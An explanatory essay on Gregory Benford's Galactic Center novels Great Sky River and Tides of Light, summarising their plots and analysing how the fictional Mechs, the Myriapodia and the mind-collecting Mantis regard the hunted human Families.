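# Gregory Benford's Great Sky River and Tides of Light: humans hunted by the Mechs

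## The two novels, their author and their story

*Great Sky River* (1987) and *Tides of Light* (1989) are science fiction novels by the American physicist Gregory Benford. They are set in the far future, when machines called Mechs, many of them intelligent, dominate the centre of the galaxy. The novels follow a few hundred people who live by scavenging among the Mechs. These people belong to Family Bishop, one of several clans on a dried-out planet called Snowglade. The central character, Killeen, is a widower with an adolescent son. In the first novel, a Mech called the Mantis hunts the Family across Snowglade until the survivors escape in an ancient starship. In the second, they reach another planet and find giant insect-like cyborgs taking it apart.

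### Benford and the Galactic Center series

Benford was born in Alabama in 1941 and worked as a scientist throughout the writing of the series. He joined the University of California, Irvine, in 1971, became professor of plasma physics and astrophysics there in 1979, and left in 2006 for a biotechnology company that studies the genetics of ageing, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Benford, Gregory*. He also studied the novels' setting, the galactic centre, and in 1988, between the two books, he published an electrodynamic model of it in the *Astrophysical Journal*. West's *The Galactic Center Companion by Gregory Benford* lists that article among the contents of Benford's 2014 guide to the series. His best-known novel outside the series is *Timescape* (1980), about scientists who try to send a warning into the past. It won the Nebula Award, which American science fiction writers vote on.

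Benford wrote the six Galactic Center novels between 1977 and 1995. The first two, *In the Ocean of Night* (1977) and *Across the Sea of Suns* (1984), take place between 1999 and 2061, according to *Galactic Center Two*, a chapter of George Slusser's book on Benford. In them, a British astronaut, Nigel Walmsley, discovers that machine intelligences and organic life have long been at war across the galaxy, and the war then reaches Earth. At the end of the second book, Walmsley has captured an alien ship that could carry the survivors home or to the galactic core.

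*Great Sky River* drops all of these characters and starts again in the far future. Bantam published it in December 1987, and it became a finalist for the 1988 Nebula. *Tides of Light* followed in early 1989 and received a Locus Award nomination in 1990. The last two novels, *Furious Gulf* and *Sailing Bright Eternity*, continue Killeen's story and bring Walmsley back. When *Tides of Light* came out, Benford told a reporter that, next to machine minds, its humans have about the social standing of cockroaches in Manhattan (*BOOKENDS*, Los Angeles Times, 1989).

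Reviewers disagreed about whether the break between the second and third books hurts the series. The novelist Larry Niven, in Reason's *Horror Stories for Bright People*, told readers they could read the first three novels in any order. But *The Galactic Center Series, Gregory Benford* (2000), a review of all six volumes, called *Great Sky River* a major letdown and complained that only an attentive reader would find any link to the earlier books.

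The sources also disagree about how much time has passed. John G. Cramer, in the Los Angeles Times' *If Homer Were to Write Science Fiction*, put the gap at several thousand years. Kleiner (2019), in *The Great Sky River Trilogy by Gregory Benford*, sets the story more than 28,000 years in the future, and the publisher's blurb sets it nearly 100,000 years after first contact with the machines. The best evidence is a timeline at the back of the novel, which, according to the blogger DED's *Book Review* (2020), puts 35,000 years between *Across the Sea of Suns* and *Great Sky River*. That places the story in roughly the year 37,000 and fits West's figure of a little over 36,000 years for the whole series.

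### How people live on Snowglade

The survivors of Walmsley's voyage and later expeditions from Earth built a civilization near the galactic centre. It flourished for thousands of years, until the Mechs noticed it and began to wear it down. Snowglade was then a damp green world with human cities. The Mechs spent about a thousand years taking it over and drying it out, since wet worlds do not suit machines. The human Families, named after chess pieces (Bishop, Rook, Knight, King), held on in fortified cities called Citadels. The Mechs destroyed those as well, six years before the main story begins, in what the Bishops call the Calamity.

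Since then they have kept moving. They number 278 in the opening chapters of *Great Sky River* (2009 edition), and some are lame, old or wounded. (Kleiner rounds the number down to two hundred.) They wear powered suits that carry them in long gliding leaps. They sleep in Troughs, the depots where Mechs come for supplies, and leave when they see a Mech coming. According to Niven, they eat an organic paste meant for partly organic machines, and they steal Mech equipment and adapt it into armour and weapons. They have also voted to switch off their sex drives to save energy for running.

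Most of the machines the Family meets are no threat. When they run through a factory yard, the manufacturing Mechs stop and pull in their limbs, and the navvies, which are simple worker Mechs, scuttle aside. Staying too long is dangerous, because even a slow factory machine will eventually send out a call that brings the Marauders. Humans use this name for the classes of Mech that can kill them, such as the Lancer, the Snout and the Rattler.

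Implants give each person a sensorium, a field of perception that combines natural and electronic senses. Killeen sees the rest of the Family as blue dots on a map that appears on his retina. He hears radio voices as if they came across the valley, fainter with distance. His detectors convey some of their readings as smells, because people remember a scent better than a string of data. He can therefore smell a Mech he has never met and know that it is new. He has little idea how any of this works. In the second novel, he times his exercise at nearly an hour without knowing exactly how long an hour is.

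Most of the knowledge the Families still have is held in recordings of their dead. An Aspect is the recorded personality of an ancestor, stored on a chip in a living person's body, and a Face is a less complete recording. All the adults carry some. Killeen has an Aspect called Arthur, fussy and arrogant, who can make sense of old machinery, and a Face called Bud, who can translate between humans and Mechs. They are also a nuisance, because they receive only a trickle of what their carrier sees and feels, crave more of it, and interrupt. Cramer compares them to the ghosts in the *Odyssey* whom Odysseus calls up with blood to ask his way home. The chip slots along Killeen's upper spine are full, so he has to give up several minor Faces to fit the outsized chip of Ling, a long-dead starship captain.

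So the Families distinguish ordinary death, after which a person may live on to some extent as an Aspect, from being suredead, which means that the mind was lost along with the body and cannot be stored.

### *Great Sky River*

The novel opens with Killeen dreaming, yet again, of the Calamity six years earlier. In the dream, he has run back alone into the burning Citadel to look for his father, Abraham, who was defending the outer walls. He finds the body of his wife, Veronica, but not Abraham's, and the Family's leader, Cap'n Fanny, orders him out. A friend then wakes Killeen, who drank too much the night before.

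That day Fanny makes Killeen lead the march for the first time. He picks up something behind them that looks large on one radar pass and small on the next. It moves fast, then slowly, and always turns up in a new place. He and Fanny decide to pretend not to notice it. Out on the open plain Killeen sees a freshly cut rock face that was not there a moment earlier, and then Fanny falls. The hillside was an illusion the pursuer had put into their senses. Fanny is suredead, and Killeen remembers that only one kind of Mech can do this, the kind she called the Mantis.

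Brown (2018), in *Man Against Machine*, gives the fullest account of what follows. The Family shelters in a Trough and chooses a new Cap'n, a capable and sour man named Ledroff. Killeen, who might have had a chance at the post, gets drunk and misses the vote. Navvies then attack them, which navvies do not normally do. Killeen destroys the larger machine in command, a Crafter, and with Arthur's help reads its memory. The memory holds records of a nearby green region, which seems hardly possible on Snowglade. Kleiner explains that the region is a Splash, a swamp that formed where an asteroid hit.

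On the way there the Bishops meet the survivors of Family Rook. While they celebrate, the Mantis strikes again and kills dozens of people. Shibo, a woman who has been travelling with the Rooks, brings it down with a weapon she designed. She is the last of Family Knight and wears a full-body exoskeleton. She and Killeen gradually become lovers. The Mantis survives the loss of this body because it is what Benford calls an anthology intelligence, a mind spread over many machine bodies.

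One night, while Killeen and Shibo are on watch, a magnetic storm gathers overhead and a voice speaks out of it. The speaker is a being made of magnetic fields that says it orbits the Eater, the huge black hole at the centre of the galaxy. It delivers a message telling Killeen not to try to build a new Citadel and to ask for the *Argo*, then fades without explaining what the *Argo* is. According to Kleiner, the message comes from Abraham, whose body Killeen never found, and urges Killeen to take the remaining Families towards the galactic centre. This scene matters more than any other for the plot of the series because it gives a destination to people who have only ever run away.

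In further attacks, Killeen's son Toby loses the use of his legs and Killeen loses the use of an arm. They then reach Metropolis, a settlement of mud huts where Family King lives under a Cap'n named Hatchet. Hatchet has agreed to raid other Mechs for supplies that a renegade Mech needs, and in return the renegade protects Metropolis. Brown takes the renegade to be the Mantis itself. Kleiner calls it only a renegade machine, and adds that Hatchet turns out to be a tool of the Mantis. Hatchet wants Bud as an interpreter for the next raid. Killeen does not trust him, but agrees to go if Toby and Shibo can come too, because the target may contain what is needed to repair Toby's legs.

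The raid brings them face to face with the Mantis. It has made a grotesque reconstruction of Fanny and forces Hatchet to have sex with it. Killeen shoots both Hatchet and the reconstruction. The Mantis still helps the humans recover the *Argo*, a starship their ancestors left behind. Before they take off, Killeen destroys the Mantis, or at least the part of it he can reach. Cramer wrote at the time that the humans had outwitted it and "perhaps" destroyed it. The caution was justified, since the Mantis returns in *Furious Gulf*.

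### *Tides of Light*

Two years later Killeen is Cap'n of the *Argo*, and the ship is nearing a yellow sun that its crew call Abraham's Star. The ship's automatic program brought them there, on a course the Mantis set for reasons nobody aboard knows. They may be heading for one of the few planets near the centre where humans can live, or for a place where the Mechs have some use for them. They now number fewer than two hundred, Bishops and others who have joined together as a new Family, which is close to the smallest number that could found a healthy population.

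The first chapters of the 2009 edition of *Tides of Light* are mostly about command. Killeen follows Ling's advice to walk the outside of the hull every day so that his crew can see him unafraid. Ling also thinks he is too soft on discipline. An armed Mech vessel has been flying alongside for a week. Killeen waits until the star is behind his own ship, then sends a young woman named Gianini to disable the Mech vessel. She finds that something has already wrecked its weapons, but a surge of current from the vessel's central mind kills her. Killeen has to live with having sent her to her death over a ship that could not have hurt them.

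The planet they reach, which they name New Bishop, is in worse condition than Snowglade. The Myriapodia, cyborgs whom the humans call cybers, have defeated the Mech civilization there and left it in ruins, and are now mining the planet from the inside. They cut into the planet and melt its interior with a cosmic string, which in physics is a hypothetical thread, extremely thin and massive, left over from the early universe. Metal rises in a golden fountain called the Syphon, and the cybers build it into a vast web in the sky that will help them travel on to the galactic centre.

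Benford tells part of the book through one of them, Quath. She belongs to a rare thoughtful type, the philosophs, and has a jealous rival named Beqqdahl. Quath's people regard humans as animals and call them Noughts. She captures Killeen, then lets him go when she realizes that the magnetic being near the black hole has a special interest in him. Killeen falls into the shaft that the string has cut and drops through the centre of the planet. DED (2023) found the episode suspiciously like a physicist's thought experiment, which is fair, since students of mechanics do work out what happens to a body that falls down a hole through a planet. It gathers speed as far as the centre, loses it on the way out, and arrives at the far side almost at rest.

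The other Bishops have meanwhile found people on the surface, the Card Tribes, whose ancestors came from the age when humans still travelled between the stars. Their ruler, His Supremacy, is a religious fanatic who wants every human to fight the cybers to the death. Kleiner notes that he is also half Mech. DED thought him a flat character and observes that Benford doesn't reveal the reason for this until the end.

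The Skysower, an enormous living thing that feeds on starlight, comes down to the planet and scatters pods, which the starving Families eat. Cybers then fight on both sides of a last battle, in which His Supremacy and Shibo die. When the *Argo* leaves for the galactic centre, Quath goes too, and Toby carries Shibo as his first Aspect. *Furious Gulf* takes up the voyage more than a year later. The ship's gardens are failing, the crew are going hungry, and Killeen, still grieving for Shibo, will not turn back.

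## How the Mechs and the Myriapodia regard humans

### Why machines rule the galaxy

According to Niven, in Reason, the Mechs descend from self-replicating artificial intelligences built by organic species that later destroyed themselves. The machines survived, spread, and attacked other organic civilizations wherever they found them. They never wipe them all out, because life and intelligence keep arising elsewhere. Niven adds that machines and organic species sometimes form alliances and change sides.

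In *Gregory Benford Interview* (2019), Benford told Jean Marie Ward that machine intelligence largely dominates the galaxy of the novels because machines last longer than people, who wear out and have short lives. He also pointed out that the galactic centre began making stars 10 billion years ago, while the Sun is only four and a half billion years old. On this account, the machines need no special genius or malice to end up in charge. If organic societies appear every so often, and some of them build self-copying machines that outlive them, then after several billion years most of the intelligence in the oldest part of the galaxy will be mechanical. Humans come from a young star in what Benford called the suburbs, and they arrive very late.

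That explains the number of machines but not their hostility, since a long-lived neighbour could just as well leave other people alone. The Mechs' behaviour when they meet someone is better evidence about their hostility.

### What each kind of Mech does when it meets people

Most Mechs on Snowglade do work that has nothing to do with humans. The navvies in the factory yard only clack in irritation when Killeen flies over them, and the manufacturing machines have no defence beyond their aluminium shells. But their calls for help can bring a response later. In Benford's opening chapters, when something starts to follow the Family, Killeen wonders whether it is a Lancer that has come because of a small raid they made a few days before.

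Marauders kill people, though often because they happen to run into them. The Family leaves its Trough on the first morning of the novel because a Snout is approaching, and the lookout assumes it is coming for supplies. Killeen also remembers a boyhood scavenging trip on which his father's party looted a run-down field station for chip parts. A Rattler came across them by chance, saw Killeen and chased him. Three men and a woman blew it up when it was two steps away from him.

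The Marauders may not exist mainly to fight humans. Niven writes that hunting people is not a high priority for the Mechs, but that their cities raid each other and their security machines are dangerous enough. If so, the Bishops are mostly running from weapons the Mechs built to use on other Mechs.

Crafters rank above the navvies and can command them. In a reader's review on Goodreads, Walt O'Hara calls Crafters a moderate threat, in the middle of the order and well below the Mantis. He also says that Mechs constantly fight among themselves and rebel against the higher minds. Brown, however, describes a collective consciousness that the Mantis has rebelled against. Cities that rob each other can belong to a collective mind only if it is fairly loose, closer to a quarrelsome federation than to a single person.

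A low-ranking machine's behaviour depends on which mind is directing it. Navvies run away from humans when left to themselves, but attack when the Crafter directs them, and navvies working with the Mantis later cripple Toby. So only the higher minds have an opinion of humans. O'Hara has the impression that these minds rarely think about humans, and regard them as annoying pests when they do.

Readers of these two novels learn how the Mechs and the Myriapodia regard humans mostly from the human side. Benford later wrote from a Mech's point of view in the novella "A Hunger for the Infinite" (1999). West explains that Benford imagined machines thinking in non-linear ways, unlike organic minds, and showed both kinds of mind struggling to communicate.

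### Indifference, pest control and fear

The Mechs did their worst damage to Snowglade without aiming it at humans. The planet's forests and rain were in their way, so they dried it out to keep their steel bodies from rusting. In the novel it rains so seldom that tractor tracks in the clay could be a century old. In a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads, Benford compares the planet seen from space to the pit of an eaten fruit, with the lights of Mech works scattered over the night side.

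After fighting off a Rattler, the Families are caught in a cloud of tiny Mechs and barely have time to understand what it is. The cloud is helping to change the climate. Brown is clear that the humans are just in the wrong place at the wrong time, and are not under attack. The episode could happen without any Mech knowing that people were there.

The Mechs also treat humans as pests, which requires noticing them. In 1989 Benford compared the humans to cockroaches in Manhattan, then paused, laughed, and told the Los Angeles Times, "And they're treated the same way." The comparison also appears in a blurb for *Great Sky River*. In *Tides of Light*, Benford calls humans "rats in the walls" of a machine civilization that spans the whole galactic centre. The image suits people who sleep in the Mechs' depots, eat their supplies and steal their parts. Stephen Case, another Goodreads reviewer, writes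 that the Mechs cleared out Snowglade's human cities like an infestation and now hunt the survivors haphazardly, like the last few cockroaches.

This comparison should be treated cautiously for two reasons. First, it always comes from humans, whether Benford joking with a reporter, the narration of Killeen's thoughts, or reviewers. Cramer, in the Los Angeles Times, thought the novel's main lesson, which Killeen learned from his father, was that it is a serious mistake to cast alien intelligence in human terms. An exterminator's contempt is a human attitude, and the Mechs may have nothing like it. Second, according to the opening chapter, the Mechs at the Citadel took "lives and selves" and left emptied bodies behind. Exterminators want nothing from the pests they kill, but at least some Mechs wanted something from people, and the Mantis wants their minds as material for art.

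The Goodreads synopsis of *Great Sky River* gives a third attitude. In it, the Mechs are machines left over from other civilizations, and they have evolved to see all biological civilization as unstable and dangerous. The best examples are in the two earlier novels, which Niven summarizes, where machines go to more trouble over humans than a pest would warrant. In *In the Ocean of Night*, a wrecked ship on the Moon contains equipment that will alert other machines to humanity's existence. In *Across the Sea of Suns*, Walmsley's expedition follows a signal to Isis, a world that machines have ruined, and a machine warship then disables the expedition's ship in another system. Meanwhile, intelligent aliens who were kidnapped have turned up in Earth's oceans. They are furious and blame humans, so Earth is soon at war.

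The Mechs have some grounds for this view. They owe their existence to species that destroyed themselves, so their history is evidence that organic societies are unstable. A species that can build thinking machines can presumably also work out how to break them.

The three attitudes are fairly consistent if the Mechs respond to humans according to how much trouble humans can cause. The Mechs fought what DED's *Book Review* calls a methodical war of attrition against human civilization at its height. Later they had only the Citadels to clear out. Later still, when 278 Bishops run through a factory yard, the machines there just wait for them to leave. On this reading, the Mechs' general policy comes from fear, but they rarely act on it when the enemy is weak enough.

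It doesn't explain everything. Kirkus Reviews' 1994 review of the fifth book, *Furious Gulf*, describes the Mechs as determined to exterminate all organic life, which is hard to reconcile with the drudges in the factory yard. Short reviews simplify, but the emphasis of the series does shift as the Bishops become more important to it. Case disliked this shift even within *Great Sky River*. He had admired the first half for its utterly inhuman machines, almost unthinking in their hostility, and felt deflated when humans turned out to be special after all. His complaint is fair, because much of the dread in the opening chapters depends on the machines not caring about humans, and the Mantis cares a great deal about them.

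### Benford's Mechs and Saberhagen's Berserkers

Science fiction readers in 1987 already knew about machines at war with life. Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers first appeared in the story "Fortress Ship" in January 1963, and SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* counts Benford's hostile machines among their descendants. *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* (2017) describes a Berserker as an intelligent machine the size of a small moon. One alien empire built the Berserkers to eradicate another. They followed their programming to the letter, eradicated both empires, and continued to pursue their single purpose of exterminating all life.

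Brown includes Benford among the many authors who took up the idea of machines that hate organic life. This is right about the books' literary ancestry but a little misleading about Snowglade. Killing people is a small part of what the Mechs do, because they also have factories to run, a climate to alter and rival cities to rob. Unlike a Berserker, a Mech may let 278 people run past it. The Mechs' other priorities are why the Bishops can live off them for six years.

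Benford also changes the reason for the killing. The Berserkers follow an order from their builders, whose weapon worked too well. Nobody seems to have ordered the Mechs to wipe out life. If the synopsis is right, they came to distrust organic civilization as they evolved. This is worse for the humans in one respect, because there is no faulty instruction to correct. But machines that adopted a policy for their own reasons can also make exceptions to it. That is why the Mechs can enter the alliances that Niven mentions, and why Hatchet can bargain with a renegade Mech. A Berserker could not honestly make either kind of agreement.

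### The Myriapodia, Quath and His Supremacy

The Myriapodia in *Tides of Light* are cyborgs and enemies of the Mechs. They are partly alive but no kinder to humans than the Mechs are, which suggests that contempt for humans does not come from being a machine. They are mining New Bishop with their cosmic string while the Card Tribes are still living on the surface. The Mechs did the same to Snowglade, but more slowly and on a smaller scale.

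The Myriapodia call a human a Nought, meaning zero. DED writes that they look down on humans as mere animals, and Roger Burk says in a Goodreads review that they see humans as noxious pests. Another Goodreads reviewer recalls a telepathic alien who marvels that people can accomplish anything with such strong and constant sexual urges, though the Bishops had once voted to switch theirs off.

The line between organism and machine is blurred. DED describes the humans as entry-level cyborgs compared with the Myriapodia, and Niven had already called the Bishops half Mech. Benford's humans also show weaker machines little consideration. Killeen hardly notices the navvies he scatters, and the Family ignores the factory machines because they can't fight back. Killeen orders Gianini to leave a charge on the disabled Mech vessel's central mind. He mourns her but never thinks about the mind, which his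 crew then blows up. The Bishops are at war and have every reason to fear Mechs, but the Mechs could offer the same excuse.

The *Argo* shows that life and machinery can coexist. Its crew grow food in transparent bubbles that swell from the hull, and Benford describes the ship as having reached a truce between the demands of life and those of machines, which humanity never managed on Snowglade. Coexistence is easier aboard the *Argo* because the ship exists to serve its crew and does not compete with them for the planet.

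Quath is the best evidence of what it takes to change a powerful creature's mind. At first she shares her people's opinion of Noughts. Kleiner attributes her release of Killeen to the interest that the Magnetic Mind, the being from the storm on Snowglade, takes in him. On that account, Killeen rises in her estimation because he has a powerful acquaintance. DED more generously writes that she comes to see humans as something more than animals, which would mean she has noticed something about humans themselves.

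Both explanations are probably true, at different points in the story. The Magnetic Mind's interest explains why Quath lets one captive go. It explains less well why she leaves with the *Argo*, or why in *Furious Gulf* she explores the strange regions near the black hole with Toby until the Mantis shoots her down. Her temperament also matters, since her rival Beqqdahl belongs to the same species and has the same advantages over humans. The Myriapodia's great power makes it easy, though not inevitable, for them to hold humans in contempt.

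His Supremacy is the hardest case for this view. Burk notes that he believes he is God, and a reader could conclude that his machine half made him a tyrant.

The half-Mech prophet's cruelty may instead be part of a Mech strategy. Tomislav, also reviewing the book on Goodreads, describes the Mechs as setting biological forms against each other, and a prophet who drives humans into battle against the cybers would serve that strategy very well. If that is his function, his cruelty shows what the Mechs want from him and little about how circuits affect a person's character. Humans without circuits have used similar methods, and one reader took him as Benford's attack on religious fundamentalism in politics and on blind obedience.

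On balance, power explains the contempt in these novels better than being a machine does. Mechs, cybers and humans all overlook whatever is too weak to trouble them. Being a machine matters less directly, because machines last, which gives them time to become powerful.

### The Mechs' long-term plan and their weakness

In *Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995), the last of the six novels, a machine called the Grey Mech blasts Walmsley and his family through a wormhole into the remote future, according to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book. There the Mechs are turning themselves into plasmas of electrons and positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons, to survive the heat death of the universe, when the stars have burned out and no usable energy remains. Ordinary matter may also decay over such spans of time, in which case metal bodies would not help and a mind would need to exist in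 something simpler. Beings who plan on this scale would see a human civilization of a few thousand years as too brief to matter much.

But the Bishops' genes contain a hidden set of infectious computer codes that can destroy the Mechs, which Walmsley rediscovers at the prompting of advanced aliens called the Highers. According to the publisher's synopsis in BingeBooks' *Sailing Bright Eternity*, the secret is divided between Toby, Killeen and Toby's grandfather, and the Mechs target all three. The Mechs in the earlier books who thought organic life dangerous were therefore right, and the factory machines that let the Bishops run past were ignoring carriers of codes that could destroy them.

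The codes work by subjecting the Mechs to intense pleasure, so the Mechs must be able to feel pleasure, and like people, they can't resist too much of it. Killeen has the same trouble on a smaller scale. When he first wakes in *Great Sky River*, a friend has just unplugged him from a stimulator and advises him to stay off it for a while.

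## The Mantis: how it hunts, records and reuses minds

The Mantis kills on a smaller scale than the Mechs that destroyed the Citadels, and takes far more trouble over it. In a publisher's blurb for Benford's novel, Killeen wonders why it kills so elaborately when it could wipe out the remaining humans in a single blast. Its attack on Cap'n Fanny shows how it hunts, and what it later does with her largely answers Killeen's question.

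### The attack on Fanny

The Mantis first appears in Benford's opening chapters as a jitter of green on Killeen's right retina, far behind the Family and, unlike a Marauder, not directly on its trail. The trace then breaks up into a muddle of blue-white points. Fanny tells Killeen to ignore its apparent size and go by speed, since no factory machine moves as fast as a Marauder, but this doesn't help much because the Mantis keeps changing speed.

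Killeen reasonably wants to pretend the Family hasn't seen its pursuer. If they shoot at something they can barely make out, they may miss, and it will come back with better equipment that their night watch can't detect. Fanny agrees, provided it is an ordinary Marauder. The plan also assumes that their instruments are accurate. By the time Fanny remarks that the pursuer should have crossed the ridge behind them, the Family is on open ground and has lost track of it.

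When Fanny falls, Killeen fires at the hillside and hears a circuit die, though he soon admits that is probably all he hit. Orange sparks in his right eye tell him that something is probing for a way into him, faster than anything he has met. Fanny manages to say that she hasn't seen this thing in years and that he shouldn't believe what he sees. Then the rock face thins, and through it he sees a city of granite ramparts humming with red energy, before the city turns back into chipped stone.

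The Mantis can do this because the Bishops see and hear partly through electronics. It broadcasts a signal that works directly on a person's sight, and it can push old images into someone's head so quickly that they can't tell which are real. It can also edit itself out of what they see. The city may be one of the old images, though Killeen has no time to think about it.

To get into a person's equipment, the Mantis needs the right combination. Killeen guesses that it found one that worked on Fanny, whose gear is old, and is now trying others to find his and Jocelyn's. Fanny knew the most about rare Mechs but was wearing some of the Family's oldest equipment, and Jocelyn is one of its more experienced fighters. DED's *Book Review* points out that so much cybernetic equipment leaves these people open to electromagnetic attack and computer viruses. They can't simply switch it off, because they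 need it to find one another and to detect Mechs.

### What suredeath means for Fanny

Killeen can't go to Fanny because he is sure the Mantis is aiming at the place where she is lying. Her line has already gone silent. Niven, in Reason, explains what makes someone suredead: a hunter machine scans the mind in one quick flash, and the scan destroys the nervous system. The Mantis therefore kills Fanny by reading her mind.

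In a passage quoted on Goodreads, the narrator says that such a loss diminishes the Family more than three or even four ordinary deaths. For centuries the Families have taught that a body's death need not hurt the survivors so deeply, because part of the person can stay with them. Fanny would have made an exceptionally useful Aspect because she had fought rare Mechs since before Killeen was born and had seen the Mantis a couple of times.

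Brown describes Fanny's consciousness and memories as beyond saving. The Bishops can't recover them, but the Mantis has kept them for itself. According to Kirkus Reviews (1987), it absorbs the minds and personalities of its victims. The human word "suredead" therefore means that a mind is lost to humans, not that it no longer exists anywhere. For Fanny, continuing to exist in the Mantis turns out to be worse than not existing at all.

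Killeen's party learns this during the raid with Hatchet. DED compares the Mantis's lair to the work of H. R. Giger, who designed the creature in the film *Alien* and often blended living bodies with machines in his art. Killeen finds and shoots the reconstruction of Fanny in the lair.

Destroying the figure probably doesn't free Fanny. The Mantis presumably made it from its recording of her, and the recording would survive. Killeen can stop this use of her, but he can't be sure there won't be another.

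### An anthology intelligence

The same difficulty protects the Mantis, because it is an anthology intelligence, a mind spread across several machines. When Shibo shoots one of its bodies, she may destroy part of the mind, but the rest keeps running in the others.

The name "anthology" fits because an anthology collects separate pieces, often written at different times. In a speech that the same reader quotes, the Mantis tells its captives that they are "the dreaming vertebrates", a curious subphylum and now quite rare. It adds that some of its "portions", themselves almost immeasurably old, remember when there were many such creatures. The portions therefore have different ages and memories, although the Mantis calls itself "I" and speaks with one voice. Unlike stored backup copies, they contribute to the conversation.

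It may also help explain why accounts of the Mantis's origin differ. Kirkus Reviews calls it one of the specialized hunters that the Mechs evolved in response to human raids, Brown calls it a renegade, and the speech makes it sound far older than any local conflict. All three could be true if the Mantis is a fairly new hunter that contains much older parts and later began to follow its own interests.

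The Mantis also uses machines that may not be part of it. Brown says that it uses lesser Mechs in unusual ways, and that the Families fight a Rattler that is behaving strangely. It must be hard for the humans to tell whether a machine is part of the Mantis or only obeying it, even after they shoot it.

Pictures of the Mantis are a little misleading because they make it look like a single creature. An unused cover sketch by Dixon (2005) shows a huge blue metal creature with bulbous, segmented eyes, watched from a crag by two tiny people. It looks as if a large enough gun could kill it, but the caption calls it an anthology intelligence, so the sketch shows only one of its bodies.

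There should be a limit to how far such a mind can spread, since nothing in Benford's books travels faster than light, as Niven notes. Signals between machines on one planet would take a small fraction of a second, but signals between stars take years, and a mind spread that far could hardly hold a single thought together. The Mantis turns up near the black hole in *Furious Gulf*, so either part of it made the journey or there is more than one Mantis.

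### Why it collects people

Kirkus Reviews describes the Mantis as curious about human psychology and says that it makes repulsive "art forms" from the personalities it absorbs. West connects the two, saying that the Mantis tries to satisfy a driving need to understand organic life by making bizarre, living art out of organic beings. On this account, the Mantis puts people together in new ways to find out how they work.

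That makes its elaborate killing easier to understand. A single blast would destroy the material, which the Mantis itself remarks is scarce, and a collector takes more care with scarce things. Ordinary Mechs drove humans close to extinction, which probably made the survivors more interesting to the Mantis.

The Mantis doesn't seem to learn much about people from recording their minds. One Goodreads reviewer writes that what a machine doesn't know about art becomes glaringly obvious once the Mantis starts to explain its project. Another, the writer David Gullen, counts the machines' failure to understand organic life and the catastrophe that follows among the most thoughtful things in the book. The scene with Fanny supports them both. The Mantis has her mind, or a good part of it, and knows that sex matters to people. It forces the two together, and either doesn't see why this horrifies the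 humans or doesn't care.

### The Families' own recordings

The Bishops also keep the dead in machines and wake them when they are useful. SF Encyclopedia calls the stored ancestors talkative but incomplete versions of the original people. DED says that the living often dismiss them as annoying, and Killeen gave up several to make room for Ling. Someone who had only heard about the Mantis's collection might therefore question the Families' right to object to it.

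Consent is the most obvious difference between how the Families record people as Aspects and how the Mantis records them. Fanny's people expect to become Aspects and regard dying unrecorded as the real disaster. That is closer to a custom than to a signed agreement, and it isn't clear that an Aspect can change its mind later. But Fanny knew the custom and spent her life among people who followed it, and she never agreed to anything with the Mantis. The Families also record people who are already dying or dead, if there is time, whereas the Mantis kills people to record them.

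The recordings also serve different purposes. An Aspect preserves some of a person's knowledge and character for their descendants to draw on. Arthur helps Killeen read a Crafter's memory, and Ling teaches him to command a ship. They may be bored and hungry for sensation, but they still take part in the life of the Family. The Mantis keeps its recording of Fanny for its own benefit and uses her to degrade another human.

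Control is less one-sided between humans and their Aspects than between the Mantis and the minds it records. A carrier decides when to call up an Aspect and can ignore it, which gives the living a great deal of power over the dead. But DED notes that every adult survivor has a duty to carry a share of the Aspects, and carriers can expect to become recordings themselves, so they have some reason to treat recordings decently. The Mantis has no such reason, and nobody else has any say in what it does.

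The Mantis may well make better recordings than humans do. One reader on Goodreads says that it can absorb whole human minds, while Aspects are only partial. If so, more of Fanny survives in the Mantis than would have survived as an Aspect in Killeen's spine. But because the Mantis now has her, there is reason to hope that its scan missed a lot.

### Hatchet's settlement and the *Argo*

The Mantis collects living minds, so it needs a supply of living people. Cramer, in the Los Angeles Times, says that it herds the survivors as well as pursuing them, and Metropolis looks very much like a pen. Hatchet's raids on other Mechs also suit the Mantis, which is a renegade. Perhaps Mechs that find a depot looted will blame the humans rather than the Mantis.

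Accounts differ on what Hatchet knew. Brown describes a truce between him and the Mantis, which would make him a partner. Kirkus Reviews says he has the cooperation of a renegade Mech, and that Killeen later learns the Mantis has been controlling Hatchet all along. Hatchet could therefore have been duped into thinking he was dealing with some other machine. Kleiner calls him a "manmech" tool of the Mantis, which could mean that it controlled machinery inside him or only that he did its work.

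Kirkus Reviews' version explains the most, because under it Killeen can hear one story when he arrives and discover another during the raid. But even in Brown's more generous account, Hatchet is a weak partner. His people get protection that nobody else on Snowglade can offer, but he can't enforce any of the terms, and the Mantis uses his body for its art as soon as it wants to.

The Mantis then helps Killeen's group recover the *Argo*. One reason may be the magnetic being that spoke to Killeen out of the storm. Kirkus Reviews calls this being powerful enough to daunt even the Mantis. The magazine also attributes the Mantis's help to the many humans who prefer to stay in the new Citadel. The Mantis can choose its next experimental victims from among them, so it is content to let the others go.

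Kleiner states that Killeen destroys the Mantis before he leaves, though the same summary describes its return in *Furious Gulf*. Kirkus Reviews mentions only that it is willing to let the humans leave. The Mantis had set the *Argo*'s course, so any defeat it suffered left its plans for the ship intact.

### Whether its strangeness saves the humans

Cramer drew a different lesson in 1987. He thought the key to the humans' salvation was something Killeen learned from his father, "Thing about aliens is, they're alien". The machines' essential alienness, he wrote, finally lets some of the humans outwit the Mantis.

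The Mantis helps a party of experienced fighters into a starship, which an enemy that wanted to win the war would not do. It has other priorities, and a human who assumed that it must want victory would misjudge it badly. The Mantis also misjudges humans. It seems not to expect Killeen to shoot its reconstruction of Fanny, or to turn on the Mantis after accepting its help.

But the Mantis's priorities are not very alien. People have always been curious about other animals, and have collected, bred, dissected and displayed them. A naturalist who keeps a breeding colony and releases a few specimens behaves much as Kirkus Reviews says the Mantis does. Killeen gets the chance to escape because the Mantis wants to study people and make things out of them, and a human could have the same wish. Stephen Case objected to this loss of strangeness.

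Cramer could reply that "curiosity" and "art" are only the nearest human words. The Mantis has to describe its project in language its captives can follow, and Kirkus Reviews puts "art forms" in quotation marks. What the Mantis feels when it finishes a piece may be nothing like what a sculptor feels. This objection is fair, and it fits the advice of Killeen's father. It weakens the argument that we understand the Mantis, but it gives little support to the claim that its strangeness saves anyone. The humans get away because the Mantis has a use for them alive, has others to replace them, and may fear their powerful friend, and those reasons would sway a human collector just as well.

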